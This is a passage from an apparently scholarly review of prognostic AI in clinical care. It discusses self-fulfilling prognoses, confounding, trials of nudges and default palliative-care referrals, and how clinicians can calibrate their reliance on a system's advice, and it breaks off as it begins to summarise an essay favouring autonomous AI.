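Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, tried to estimate how many patients might have been like Blake. They studied 2,391 patients who were comatose after a cardiac arrest at one American centre. Of these, 1,431 died after staff limited or withdrew life support, or from organ failure or another arrest. Groups of three or four experts reviewed each case and estimated the patient's chance of waking up and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued. In 64% of cases at least one expert put the chance at 1% or more, and in 14% at least one put it at 10% or more. All the experts put it at 10% or more in only 18 cases.

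The experts were judging outcomes that never happened. They knew that the patients had died, and they had developed their judgement in a field where doctors rarely learn of mistaken prognoses. The study can't establish how many patients would have recovered, but its findings make it hard to count all these deaths as correct predictions.

Patients whose treatment continued provide better evidence. *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) followed 101 patients in eight German hospitals. All were still comatose three days after a cardiac arrest, and none had life support withdrawn in the first four weeks. A year later, 33 had a good outcome. Single warning signs in the first week were sometimes wrong. Of the 29 patients who recovered well and had been tested for pupil and corneal reflexes, 5 (17%)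 had lacked them. Of the 15 patients with two or more unfavourable signs in the first week, one recovered well. By day 14, 16 patients had two or more unfavourable signs, and none of them recovered well.

Sixteen patients are too few to rule out occasional errors, but large South Korean and Italian studies, where withdrawal had much less influence, also found no errors when two signs agreed. Self-fulfilment therefore can't explain all of these tests' apparent accuracy. Self-fulfilment is a greater concern when doctors decide early. At the American centre, half the withdrawals for a poor neurological prognosis came within 76 hours of the arrest. *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments* also found that withdrawal after severe brain injury often came within days of admission, although the Neurocritical Care Society recommends waiting at least 72 hours.

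All these prognoses came from doctors and standard tests, not from AI. But an AI model trained on ordinary hospital records would have the same problem, because it would learn from deaths that followed withdrawal as if the illness alone had caused them.

### Disputes about futile treatment

Doctors may call a treatment futile because it is very unlikely to work, or because the patient's quality of life would be very poor even if it did. In *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026) point out that any numerical cut-off for "very unlikely", whether 1% or 0.01%, is arbitrary. A patient who will certainly die without a treatment may reasonably want it even if it rarely works. A better prognosis can correct a family's or a doctor's mistaken belief about the odds, but it can't settle whether the treatment is worth trying at those odds.

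A judgement that treatment is futile can also reinforce itself. If doctors stop treating patients with a certain condition, more of those patients die, and the higher death rate makes treatment look futile for the next patient. Prince and colleagues warn that AI could make this worse by learning from the results of its own advice, and that the effect would grow as more hospitals used it. *The PALLI-AI Framework*, a checklist for AI tools in palliative care, notes that generic guidance largely leaves out this hazard.

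Prince and colleagues propose giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. Developers could also learn from patients whom doctors treated despite a poor prognosis. This would help, but those patients may be unusual. For example, their doctors may have noticed a hopeful sign that nobody recorded. Prince and colleagues also argue that a model consistently more accurate than doctors could make futility disputes easier to resolve. That is plausible, but deaths after withdrawal of treatment are not evidence that a model is more accurate.

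### Who is offered ECMO

Rules about who may have ECMO (extracorporeal membrane oxygenation, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body) could create a similar loop. In a hypothetical example from Balcarcel and colleagues, a model built on records from 2015 to 2020 gives a 9% chance of survival to a patient with severe lung failure after a stem cell transplant. The hospital doesn't offer ECMO below 10%, so the patient goes without it and dies. After several years of this policy, analysts retrain the model on the new records and it predicts 0% for similar patients. ECMO may have improved in the meantime, but the hospital can't tell because it hasn't given ECMO to any of these patients.

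Doctors can get into a similar position without a model. *High-risk extracorporeal membrane oxygenation in immunocompromised children with acute respiratory failure* describes a hospital where four children received ECMO after a stem cell transplant and none could be weaned off it. The hospital's doctors are reluctant to offer ECMO to such children because of these cases and the high death rates reported elsewhere. Yet some small studies suggest that survival has risen from 10–20% to about 30% over two decades.

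A group with poor average survival can also include a subgroup that does much better. *Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation in critically ill patients* cites a study of 37 transplant recipients, of whom seven (19%) survived. Six of the 13 patients who started ECMO more than 240 days after the transplant survived, compared with one of the other 24. The numbers are small, but excluding all transplant recipients would deny ECMO to a group in which nearly half survived.

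The published models can't show who benefits from ECMO. *Clinical decision support for ExtraCorporeal Membrane Oxygenation* counts 58 models for predicting death, all built from patients who were already on ECMO. Yet *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) reports that the stated main aim of 11 of the 58 studies was to support the decision to start ECMO. These models estimate survival with ECMO among patients whom doctors chose for it, but the decision also requires an estimate of survival without it.

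### Predicting the outcome with and without treatment

Prediction under intervention means estimating a patient's expected outcome under each treatment option. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses X for the known facts about the patient, Y(1) for the outcome with treatment and Y(0) for the outcome without it. The model estimates E[Y(1) | X] and E[Y(0) | X], the average outcomes of patients like this one if all were treated and if none were. The difference is the expected effect of treatment.

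An ordinary model gives a single estimate. *From algorithms to action* notes that this estimate assumes doctors will keep making the same treatment decisions as before. Van Geloven and colleagues describe a well-known example, a model meant to identify pneumonia patients who could safely stay at home. It predicted a low risk of death for patients with asthma because they had often received intensive hospital care. Sending them home would have removed the care that kept their risk low.

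Changing the treatment entry in an ordinary model doesn't solve the problem. Van Geloven and colleagues tried this with a New Zealand model of cardiovascular disease. The model gives a five-year risk of 11% for a woman who smokes and takes blood pressure drugs, and 8% for the same woman without the drugs. The risk is probably higher with the drugs because doctors prescribed them to people with a history of high blood pressure, which itself raises the risk and which the model leaves out. This history is a confounder, a factor that influences both the treatment and the outcome. The difference between the two figures therefore doesn't mean that she should stop taking the drugs.

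A hidden confounder can make a helpful treatment look harmful. Suppose that 200 patients have identical records, but 100 of them look gravely ill to the doctor at the bedside. Treatment lowers the risk of death from 60% to 40% for those who look gravely ill and from 20% to 10% for the others. Doctors treat 80 of the patients who look gravely ill and 20 of the others. Of the 100 treated patients, 34 die (32 who looked gravely ill and 2 who didn't). Of the 100 untreated patients, 28 die (12 who looked gravely ill and 16 who didn't). The risk would be 40% if doctors treated no one and 25% if they treated everyone, but an analyst with only the records would conclude that treatment raises the risk from 28% to 34%.

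More patients with the same kind of record would only make the wrong answer more precise. *Confounder Detection via Treatment Intent* (2026) shows this problem in intensive care, where an analysis assuming no hidden confounding would conclude that mechanical ventilation increases deaths among the patients who receive it.

To avoid this error, analysts need data on every important factor that influenced both treatment and outcome, and on when treatment started and stopped. They also need both treated and untreated patients of each kind. A hospital that never offers ECMO after a transplant, for example, has no treated transplant patients to compare. A randomised trial removes confounding because it assigns treatment at random, but trials are often small and exclude many of the patients doctors see.

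With ordinary records, analysts can give patients different weights so that the treated and untreated groups resemble each other, but only on facts that were recorded. *Learning Risk Scores Robust to Unobserved Confounders* (2026) reports simulations in which the calibration error of a standard weighting method rose from 0.06 without hidden confounding to 0.25 at the strongest level tested.

To reduce the problem, *Confounder Detection via Treatment Intent* proposes showing doctors pairs of patients, one treated and one untreated, and asking why the decisions differed. The answers may reveal a factor that researchers can start recording. *Nonparametric Bounds for Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Treatment Rules* (2025) develops methods that give a range of possible results without assuming that all such factors have been recorded. These ranges can be too wide to guide a decision. In the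 study by Elmer and colleagues, 26% of patients had a good outcome, but the figure would be 86% if every patient with an uncertain outcome could have recovered.

In *Precision psychiatry*, Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025) say it is an overstatement to claim that any non-causal prediction model may be futile or harmful. They argue that such models are meant to estimate the probability of an outcome, not the effect of changing a risk factor.

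Doctors also have a good reason for often basing treatment on risk alone. *Making predictions under interventions* explains that people at higher risk commonly gain more from treatment, while the harms stay the same or rise more slowly. If a drug cuts everyone's risk by a quarter, it lowers a 20% risk by five percentage points and a 4% risk by one, so ranking patients by an ordinary risk estimate also ranks them by benefit. This link also holds in the radiotherapy example, where the centre did harm by treating the low-risk patients instead. But it doesn't always hold. Intensive care would help the woman in the bay next to the 74-year-old man more than it would help him, although her risk is lower. Using an ordinary model to allocate a treatment therefore requires evidence, preferably from trials, that the patients at highest risk gain most from it.

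Van Geloven and colleagues suggest that ordinary models could instead be limited to uses such as psychological support and care planning. The 30% prediction for the 74-year-old man is reason enough to ask him what he wants from his care.

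## How a prognosis leads to a clinical decision

Hospitals that install prognostic systems usually assume that better-informed clinicians will act differently and that their patients will do better as a result. Either assumption can be wrong, so it helps to consider separately what clinicians believe, what they do and what happens to their patients.

Suppose the 74-year-old man's ward doctor puts his risk of dying within 30 days at 15%, then raises her estimate to 25% after seeing the system's 30%. This changes her decision about whether to discuss goals of care with him only if her threshold for that discussion lies between 15% and 25%. At a threshold of 10% she would have talked to him anyway, and at 50% she still wouldn't. Even if the new estimate crosses her threshold, she has to find the time, and the conversation may change little about his care if he has already told his family and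 his own doctor what he wants.

### Better estimates, unchanged recommendations

In their study of absolute and relative prognoses, Parikh and colleagues tested whether doctors who change their estimate of a patient's life expectancy also change their decisions about care. They gave 51 American oncologists three written cases of advanced lung cancer. For each case, the doctors estimated life expectancy in months and said whether they would refer the patient to palliative care and discuss advance care planning. The doctors then reread the case with one added sentence giving an algorithm's prediction, and answered the same questions.

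The share of accurate estimates rose from 54.9% without the algorithm to 75.8% with it. Accuracy reached 82.3% when the doctors saw an absolute prognosis and 88.2% when they saw both an absolute and a relative one. When they saw only a relative prognosis, such as "poor", accuracy was 56.8%, about the same as without the algorithm.

The algorithm was hypothetical. The researchers took each patient's life expectancy from a published score, the Lung Cancer Prognostic Index, and adjusted some of the figures on the advice of five specialists. They wrote the algorithm's prediction as a range around that figure, and they counted a doctor's estimate as accurate if it fell within 33% of the same figure. For example, the figure for a 65-year-old waitress whose cancer had spread to her liver was 21 months. The algorithm's range was 18 to 24 months, and a doctor's estimate counted as accurate if it was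 between about 14 and 28 months.

A doctor who copied the algorithm was therefore always right. The study shows that oncologists will shift their estimates towards a number they are given, but not that a real algorithm would make them more accurate. A wrong number might have shifted their estimates just as far. The scoring also put the relative form at a disadvantage, because the doctors had to answer in months.

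After seeing the algorithm's prognosis, the doctors changed 1.3% of their recommendations on advance care planning (about two of 153) and 0.7% of those on palliative care (about one of 153). But the study left little room for change. For the sickest patient, a man with a life expectancy of 4.5 months, 98% of the doctors had already recommended advance care planning and 94% palliative care. For the woman with the best prognosis, the figures were only 65% and 43%, but a doctor who learns that a patient will probably live three more years has no new reason to hurry. The doctors had also committed themselves to an answer moments earlier. The result is therefore weaker evidence against prognostic systems than it first appears.

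Firmer evidence comes from REVEAL-HF, a trial that randomly assigned 3,124 adults in hospital with heart failure to usual care or to an alert that showed their clinicians the risk of death within a year (Healio, 2022). *Provision of 1-year mortality data for patients hospitalized with heart failure* (Kim, 2022) reports no significant difference between the groups in prescriptions, implanted defibrillators, palliative care referrals or readmissions within 30 days. In both groups, referrals rose equally with the patient's risk, so the clinicians probably already had a fair idea of who was sickest.

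AJMC quotes the investigators as concluding that the "information-alone approach" had limited utility, but they said the figure might have helped some patients in a subgroup too small for the trial to detect. Tariq Ahmad, one of the investigators, told Healio that clinicians don't know what to do with a risk score unless it comes with recommendations for each level of risk.

### Reminders and default orders

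Other trials used nudges to tie the prognosis to a particular action. A nudge changes how a choice is presented to make one option more likely while leaving the others open. A nudge can be a reminder, or a default that takes effect unless someone opts out.

The best-known trial, reported in *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians* (Manz, Parikh and colleagues, 2020), took place in nine cancer clinics at the University of Pennsylvania. It aimed to increase serious illness conversations, which follow a guide and cover the patient's priorities, goals and understanding of the prognosis. Every Thursday, a machine-learning model estimated the risk of death within 180 days for all patients with appointments the following week. Each clinician then received an email showing how many of these conversations they had held in the past four weeks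 and how that compared with their colleagues. The email linked to a list of up to six of the coming week's highest-risk patients, all with a risk of at least 10%. On the morning of each listed patient's visit, a text message reminded the clinician to consider a conversation, unless they had opted out for that patient.

The clinics adopted the system in a random order over several months. *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* (Manz, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) followed 20,506 patients for 40 weeks. Clinicians documented a serious illness conversation at 3.4% of high-risk patients' visits before the system was adopted and at 13.5% afterwards. Some of this rise may have had other causes, because most visits with the system took place in the later months of the trial. The odds of a conversation rose 4.5-fold in the raw figures, but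 2.6-fold after adjustment for clinic and period.

Penn kept the text messages, and *Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer* (Takvorian, Gabriel and colleagues, 2024) tested whether further nudges would help. All 4,450 patients had a predicted risk of at least 10%, and all their clinicians received the texts. The researchers randomised whether clinical teams also received weekly comparisons with their peers, and whether patients received a short questionnaire before the visit. Within six months, 11.2% of patients in the text-only group had a documented conversation, compared with 11.5% when either peer comparison or the questionnaire was added and 14.1% when both were. The evidence that the combination helped was borderline (p = 0.049).

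Adding peer comparison alone to the texts thus made almost no difference. It probably explains little of the increase in the first trial either, because the clinicians had already been receiving peer comparisons for about a year before the trial began, and only the list and the texts were new.

A default referral requires even less of the clinician. *Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer* (Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues, 2025) studied 562 patients with advanced lung or digestive cancers at 15 clinics in Tennessee. In seven of the clinics, oncologists received a message about each patient the software had flagged, and a referral to palliative care went ahead unless they replied within 48 hours with a reason to stop it. A nurse then telephoned the patient and offered a visit. Oncologists opted out for 31 of the 296 patients in these clinics, and 166 of the other 265 accepted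 the offer. In all, 130 of the 296 (43.9%) completed a consultation within 12 weeks, compared with 8.3% of patients in the eight clinics without the default. All 15 clinics had been receiving peer comparisons of their referral rates for two years, which had evidently not been enough to make consultations common.

This trial provides more evidence about defaults than about prognosis, because the software scored patients' need for palliative care, not their chance of dying. It added up risk factors from a national guideline, and a single point was enough to flag a patient with stage IV cancer.

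Tools that leave the referral to the doctor can have much less effect. In *A novel referral system to optimize timing to specialized palliative care* (2026), oncologists completed a digital form at every visit that combined symptoms, prognostic indicators and the complexity of the case. Over 24 weeks, 21% of 190 patients received a referral, compared with 20% of 190 before the hospital introduced the form, though referrals came earlier in breast and prostate cancer. This hospital had a much higher starting rate than the one in Tennessee, so the contrast between them is only suggestive.

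### What changed for patients

The Penn and Tennessee trials both followed what happened to the patients who died. In the table, "hospice" means care for people near the end of life.

| Trial | Outcome among patients who died | Without the system | With the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manz and colleagues | Cancer drugs in the last 14 days | 10.4% | 7.5% |
| | Intensive care in the last 30 days | 16.9% | 15.7% |
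| | Death in hospital | 11.7% | 11.9% |
| | Any hospice care | 59.6% | 60.6% |
| Parikh and colleagues | Cancer drugs in the last 14 days | 16.1% | 6.5% |
| | Hospice care only in the last 3 days | 13.8% | 9.8% |

Only the late use of cancer drugs clearly changed. It fell, which is probably an improvement, since guidelines count such treatment as a sign of poor care. But the Tennessee result is based on just 6 of 92 patients against 14 of 87. At Penn, use among the patients the model had flagged fell from 8.3% to 7.2%, which could be chance, so it's hard to credit the model with the overall reduction.

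In Tennessee, 31.1% of patients died within 24 weeks with the default and 32.7% without it. Neither trial set out to prolong life, but the similar death rates are some reassurance that a flag did not lead staff to give up on patients. Patients did not report better quality of life or feel more heard and understood by staff. But only about half of those who completed the first questionnaire completed another at 24 weeks, so the trial could have missed a benefit. The Penn trial measured neither outcome. In the later trial by Takvorian and colleagues, between 7.6% and 8.4% of patients in every group received a palliative care referral, and aggressive treatment near death did not differ significantly between groups.

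Several things could explain why more conversations and consultations changed so little else. An oncologist can decide not to order another round of chemotherapy, but hospice care also depends on what is available locally. The Tennessee patients who saw the palliative care team typically had about three visits, whereas patients had up to six in earlier trials that improved quality of life. Also, a note in the record does not show that the conversation was good.

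The same pattern appears in *Enhancing goals of care discussions* (Poco, Shah and Malhotra, 2026), a review of 51 mostly American studies of nudges to clinicians. Documented discussions rose in the pooled results, but only 5 of the 19 studies that measured palliative care referrals found an increase, and none of the 5 that measured length of hospital stay found a change. Both studies that assessed the quality of communication found an improvement.

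### Matching surgical care to predicted risk in Denmark

A Danish programme used each patient's predicted risk of death within a year of bowel cancer surgery to decide how much care they received (Nikitaras, Tsoti and Pramateftakis, 2026, *Artificial intelligence in colorectal cancer multidisciplinary decision-making*). Its researchers built the prediction model from the records of 18,403 people who had undergone the surgery, tested it on 806 others and then used it in the care of 194. The model sorted patients into four risk groups. Each group had its own package of care before, during and after the operation, with more intensive packages for groups at higher risk.

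Severe complications occurred in 19.1% of these patients, compared with 28.0% of patients who had received standard care. For 194 patients, that means about 37 with severe complications instead of the 54 expected at the earlier rate. Medical complications fell from 37.3% to 23.7%, and readmissions also fell. The University of Copenhagen's *Cancer patients experience fewer complications with help from artificial intelligence* (2025) reports an associated saving of about 18,000 kroner per patient.

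These outcomes matter to patients, and the differences are large. But the study compared patients treated before the programme began with those treated afterwards. Anything else that changed in the meantime could have contributed, such as better surgical technique, a different mix of patients or the extra attention that staff give to a new project.

Even if the programme caused the whole improvement, the predictions may not have contributed to it. The programme introduced the model and the care packages together, and Nikitaras and colleagues point out that the study could not separate their effects. The extra preparation might have worked as well if surgeons had used their own judgement to choose who received it, or every patient might have benefited from more of it.

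### Separating the prediction from the prompt

The cancer trials have the same difficulty, since they introduced a new way of choosing patients and a new way of prompting clinicians together. Manz and colleagues acknowledge that their trial can't separate the effects of the two, but its results provide some evidence. Conversations also became more common with patients whom the model had not flagged, rising from 0.9% of visits to 3.0%. Clinicians received no texts about these patients, yet the adjusted odds of a conversation doubled, not far short of the 2.6-fold increase for flagged patients. Of the 1,262 conversations documented while the system was running, 752 were with unflagged patients.

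Manz and colleagues suggest that the lists got clinicians into the habit of thinking about the risk of death. If so, the predictions had an indirect effect. The weekly emails could also explain the result, because they counted conversations with any patient.

The Tennessee results are clearer evidence that the default caused the increase. The consultation rate rose about as much among patients with scores of 3 or less (from 7.8% to 43.6%) as among those with higher scores (from 9.5% to 44.9%). If the score had persuaded the oncologists, the rate should have risen more among patients with high scores.

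Defaults also work without a prediction. Penn LDI, a health policy institute, describes a 2024 trial in which hospitals ordered palliative care consultations by default for patients with serious illnesses such as dementia or kidney failure. Consultations took place for 43.9% of these patients, compared with 16.6% under usual care, while length of stay was nearly the same, at 4.9 and 5 days. This 2.6-fold increase is not unusual for a nudge. Poco and colleagues pooled randomised trials of all kinds of nudges and found that they multiplied the odds of a documented discussion by 2.2 (95% interval 1.5 to 3.2). That figure may be somewhat too high, since none of the trials had a low risk of bias.

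*Nudging clinicians to promote serious illness communication for critically ill patients* (2025) tested two prompts in the electronic record, one about making a prognosis and one about acting on it. The trial covered 3,500 hospital stays by patients with chronic serious illness who had spent at least 48 hours on a ventilator, and it tested each prompt alone and both together. The first prompt asked intensive care staff to document how well they expected the patient to be functioning in six months. The second asked whether they had offered comfort-focused care and, if not, why not. According to CAPC's *Clinical trial evaluates electronic nudges to improve ICU clinicians serious illness communication*, the second prompt raised discharges to hospice from 7.3% to 10.9%, with no significant effect on mortality. Clinicians made the prognoses themselves, so the trial does not show what an AI estimate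 would have added.

The prediction is still useful for choosing which patients the reminders are about. At Penn, 35% of the flagged patients died by the end of the study, compared with 3.4% of the others. Flagged patients accounted for about one visit in seven, so texts about every patient would have meant about seven times as many messages, and clinicians would probably have stopped reading them. The model's main contribution may have been to keep the number of reminders tolerable. However, it had not flagged 44% of the patients who died.

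To measure that contribution, a trial could send the same reminders in every clinic and vary only the source of the names. Half the clinics would get lists from the model, and half would get equally long lists from a simple rule, such as stage IV cancer. Any difference in results would come from the prediction. Another group of clinics could get the model's lists without reminders, to show how much the reminders add. Because the two kinds of list would name different people, the researchers would have to measure results among all patients. They could measure, for instance, what share of the patients who died had had a conversation beforehand. At Penn this share rose from 19.5% to 31.4%.

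Danish researchers are now running a trial of this kind. MedPath's *The AIDPRO-CRC Trial* describes the design. Eight hospitals choose from the same four care packages for every patient. A surgeon enters the same 12 facts about each patient, and the software randomly assigns the patient to one of two groups. For one group, the software shows the predicted risk of death within a year and suggests a package based on risk cut-offs of 1%, 5% and 15%, but the surgeon may overrule it. For the other group, the surgeon chooses the package without a prediction. The trial began in October 2025 and is due to include 1,200 patients, according to Clinical Trials Finder's *AI-Driven Personalized Perioperative Management in Colorectal Cancer*.

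This isolates the effect of the prediction much better than the earlier study did, but it may understate that effect in ordinary use. Entering the 12 facts could make surgeons more systematic even when they see no prediction, and those who see the model's suggestions for some patients may start to sort the others in the same way. The trial also can't show whether the patients at highest risk gain most from intensive care packages, because both groups receive care according to risk.

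The predictions can change outcomes only for patients whom the surgeon and the model would place in different packages. Suppose their choices differ for one patient in five, or 120 of the 600 in each group. If better placement lowered severe complications among those 120 from 28% to 19%, about 11 fewer patients would have them, a difference of less than two percentage points across the whole group. Chance alone often produces a difference that large between two groups of 600, so the trial could find no significant effect even if the predictions helped.

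## What well-calibrated trust in a system means

Advice from a prognostic system matters most when it differs from what the clinician already thinks. Suppose the system gives the 74-year-old man a 30% risk of dying within 30 days, and his doctor had estimated 15%. She can keep her own figure, adopt the system's or settle somewhere in between. The best choice depends on how often she and the system are each right about patients like him.

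Trust is the expectation that a system will help when the outcome is uncertain, while reliance is what a clinician does with the system's advice. Calibrated trust matches how reliable the system is for the case at hand, so it should vary from patient to patient. For example, a doctor has good reason to trust Epic's End-of-Life Care Index more when it ranks a mixed group of older patients than when it ranks patients with metastatic cancer.

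Trust in a system can be too high or too low. In *The next frontier in healthcare simulation is human-AI teaming*, Shaikh and Eppich (2026) describe overtrust as accepting advice without enough scrutiny and undertrust as rejecting advice that would have been useful. Most experiments use narrower terms for behavior that researchers can count. Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice.

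### Why questionnaires and acceptance counts mislead

Trust questionnaires measure how clinicians feel about a system in general. A doctor may rate a system highly and still override it for a particular patient, or rate it poorly and follow it anyway because she is alone on a night shift and has no time to form her own estimate. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on reliance and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence don't necessarily show whether people rely on AI appropriately. In one experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), adding an explanation to the AI's prediction made participants more confident but no more accurate.

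Counting how often clinicians accept the advice measures behaviour, but it includes decisions they would have made anyway. If a doctor has already decided to call the palliative care team and the system recommends the same thing, that counts as acceptance even though the advice didn't affect her decision. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that reliance can't be inferred when the person and the AI agreed from the start. To avoid this problem, researchers usually ask participants to answer first, then show them the advice and let them revise. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed did so. On a ward, the score is often in the chart before the doctor has formed a view, so the hospital can't tell what she would have done without it.

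A rejection can be just as hard to interpret. A doctor who dismisses a sepsis alert because she gave antibiotics an hour ago has not misjudged the system. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, argue that trust, reliance and acceptance often don't show when a system is useful to clinicians.

### A worked example with 100 patients

Suppose a clinician and a system each answer yes or no to the same question about 100 patients, such as whether the patient will die within 30 days.

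| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 60 | 10 |
| Clinician wrong | 20 | 10 |

Out of 100 patients, the clinician working on her own is right about 70, and the system is right about 80. Because there are only two possible answers, they agree on the 60 patients they both get right and the 10 they both get wrong. She has to choose between her answer and the system's only for the other 30. In the ten cases where both are wrong, nothing alerts her to the mistake.

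If she follows the system in 70% of disagreements, regardless of which is right, she gains 14 of the 20 cases that only the system had right and keeps 3 of the 10 that only she had right. Her score is 60 + 14 + 3 = 77, which is higher than the 70 she would have scored alone but lower than the 80 she would have scored by always following the system.

If a clinician can't tell good advice from bad and follows the system's advice in a random share r of the cases where they disagree, her score is 70 + 10r, which is highest when r is 1. Accepting 100% of the advice can therefore be right even though a fifth of it is wrong.

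To beat the system she has to be selective. Let a be the share of disagreements in which she follows the system when it is right, and b the share in which she follows it when it is wrong. Her score is then

60 + 20a + 10(1 − b) = 70 + 20a − 10b.

This exceeds 80 only when 2a − b is greater than 1, which means she must reject more pieces of wrong advice than right advice. If she follows 90% of the right advice, she must follow less than 80% of the wrong advice. If she follows only 70% of the right advice, she must follow less than 40% of the wrong advice, which is much harder. With perfect selection (a = 1, b = 0), she would score 90.

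The acceptance rate shows very little of this. Two clinicians might each follow the system in 20 of the 30 disagreements, so that both agree with it on 90 patients. One follows it in exactly the 20 cases where it is right and gets 90 patients right. The other follows it in all 10 cases where it is wrong and 10 of the 20 where it is right, and gets 70 right, no better than without the system. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) makes the same point with a system that is right two thirds of the time. People who accept two thirds of its advice could be right in anywhere from 33.3% to 100% of cases.

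A study of reliance should therefore report a and b separately. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) does this by looking only at disagreements. It measures over-reliance as b and under-reliance as 1 − a.

### Too much reliance or too little discernment

Even with these two measures, a trainer can choose the wrong remedy. Suppose the clinician follows 18 of the 20 pieces of right advice and all 10 pieces of wrong advice, for a score of 78. Ten of her errors come from over-reliance and two from under-reliance, but urging her to be more sceptical in general would lead her to reject right advice too, which is twice as common as wrong advice. Unless she can learn to recognise the wrong advice, she would do better to follow the system every time.

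Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, found this kind of contradiction in published experiments. Human-AI teams did worse than the AI alone, which suggested that people should have followed it more, yet most of the loss came from following wrong advice. The framework therefore separates reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, from discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases (this use of "discrimination" is unrelated to the AUC).

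The clinician who scored 77 fell 13 points short of the possible 90. She followed the system in 21 disagreements, and would have scored 89 if she had chosen the best 21 to follow. Her reliance loss is therefore 1 point and her discrimination loss is 12, so telling her to trust the system a bit less would add almost nothing to her score.

This calculation assumes that she had the information needed to tell right advice from wrong. If she didn't, the best attainable score was 80, not 90. Guo and colleagues therefore judge people against the best decisions anyone could make with the information at hand. By that standard, a doctor who follows a well-founded estimate that turns out wrong has not over-relied on it.

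In prognosis, the advice is usually a probability, which one patient's outcome can't prove right or wrong. Researchers can instead measure how far a doctor's estimate moves towards the advice. A doctor who goes from 15% to 25% after seeing the system's 30% has moved two thirds of the way. Researchers can only judge whether that was too far by checking, over many patients, whether her revised estimates fit the outcomes better than her first ones and better than the system's.

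### Who is more accurate, and whether the errors differ

How a clinician should use a system's advice depends on which of them is more accurate on this task with these patients, and on how much their mistakes overlap. Throughout the table, the clinician is right about 70 patients and the system about 80, and only the overlap changes.

| Overlap of errors | Both right | Only system right | Only clinician right | Both wrong | Best possible score |
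|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 70 | 10 | 0 | 20 | 80 |
| Partial (the example above) | 60 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 90 |
| None | 50 | 30 | 20 | 0 | 100 |

If the clinician's errors overlap completely with the system's, she is never right when the system is wrong, so her review can only do harm. Errors that overlap this way are correlated. Errors with no overlap are fully complementary, and the two disagree whenever either is wrong. Agreement is also more reassuring when errors overlap less. When the two agree, they are right in 78% of cases with complete overlap, 86% with partial overlap and 100% with none.

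When the system is more accurate than the clinician but they make different errors, she does best to follow it by default and override it when she has a specific reason. When she is more accurate, she should rely on her own judgement by default and look again if the system's prediction differs from hers. She can ignore the system if it is never right when she is wrong.

There is some evidence that people and AI systems make different errors. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study in which groups of several people and several AI systems gave the most reliable diagnoses, because each side could compensate for the other's systematic mistakes. The cases were written descriptions, and the researchers combined answers that people and systems had already given, which is easier than getting one busy doctor to weigh a second opinion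 correctly. The City of Hope study of prognosis also suggests this, since predictions of death that the clinicians and the model shared were right more often than either's predictions overall.

Average accuracy can also hide which cases call for more trust. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar, a Harvard researcher, on 227 radiologists who read chest X-rays, a diagnostic task. The AI had a higher AUC than 78% of them, yet AI assistance did not improve their average accuracy, because they gave its output too little weight. Assistance worked best when the radiologist was unsure and the AI's confidence was high, and it made readings worse when the AI's confidence was low. Rajpurkar proposed letting the AI read the cases where its confidence is high and showing its output on the rest only to radiologists who are unsure.

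### Counting the same evidence twice

A second opinion adds less information if it rests on the same facts as the first. Suppose that 10% of patients on a ward die within 30 days (odds of 1 to 9). The system uses a patient's chart to raise this estimate to 30% (odds of 3 to 7), which makes the odds nearly four times as high. His doctor has read the same chart and independently reached 30%. If she treats the two estimates as independent evidence, she will multiply the odds by nearly four again and get 62%. But the right estimate is still 30% if both came from the same blood tests and diagnoses.

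Psychologists call this mistake correlation neglect. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) derives when it makes a person less accurate with AI than alone. In the paper's model, λ is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has, and β is the weight the person gives the AI, with 1 meaning full weight. A weak AI can make someone who completely ignores the overlap less accurate whenever λ is greater than 1 − β/2, which equals one half at full weight.

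If the person's and the AI's evidence overlap by 90% and the person gives the AI full weight, the pair is more accurate than either member alone only when the AI's evidence is between about 0.80 and 1.07 times as strong as the person's. Below that range the person does better alone, and above it the AI does. Distrust partly protects against double-counting, because a person who gives the AI half weight is at risk only when the overlap exceeds 75%. A person who allowed correctly for the overlap would never lose accuracy by seeing the advice.

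Kong and colleagues then applied the model to an earlier experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. The workers got 61% right alone and 82% with AI. Those paired with GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, got 85% right, while GPT-4o alone got 88%. When they disagreed with GPT-4o, they followed it 70% of the time, whereas a rule based on their own confidence and GPT-4o's record would have followed it about 92% of the time. Double-counting was a minor problem because the estimated overlap was only 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for a weaker model. The overlap is probably much larger when a doctor and a prognostic model both work from the same chart, but these figures can't show how much larger.

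A doctor can reduce the risk by asking what her own estimate and the system's are based on. If she relied on the albumin and the scan, and the system used both, a matching estimate should hardly raise her confidence. Her estimate adds information the system may not have if she based it on seeing that the man can't get out of bed.

### The case for AI without the doctor

If a system is more accurate and its users can't tell when it is wrong, the example suggests removing the user. Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026), in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, make this argument for much of medicine. Their essay, which appeared in the journal JAMA in August, has four main steps:

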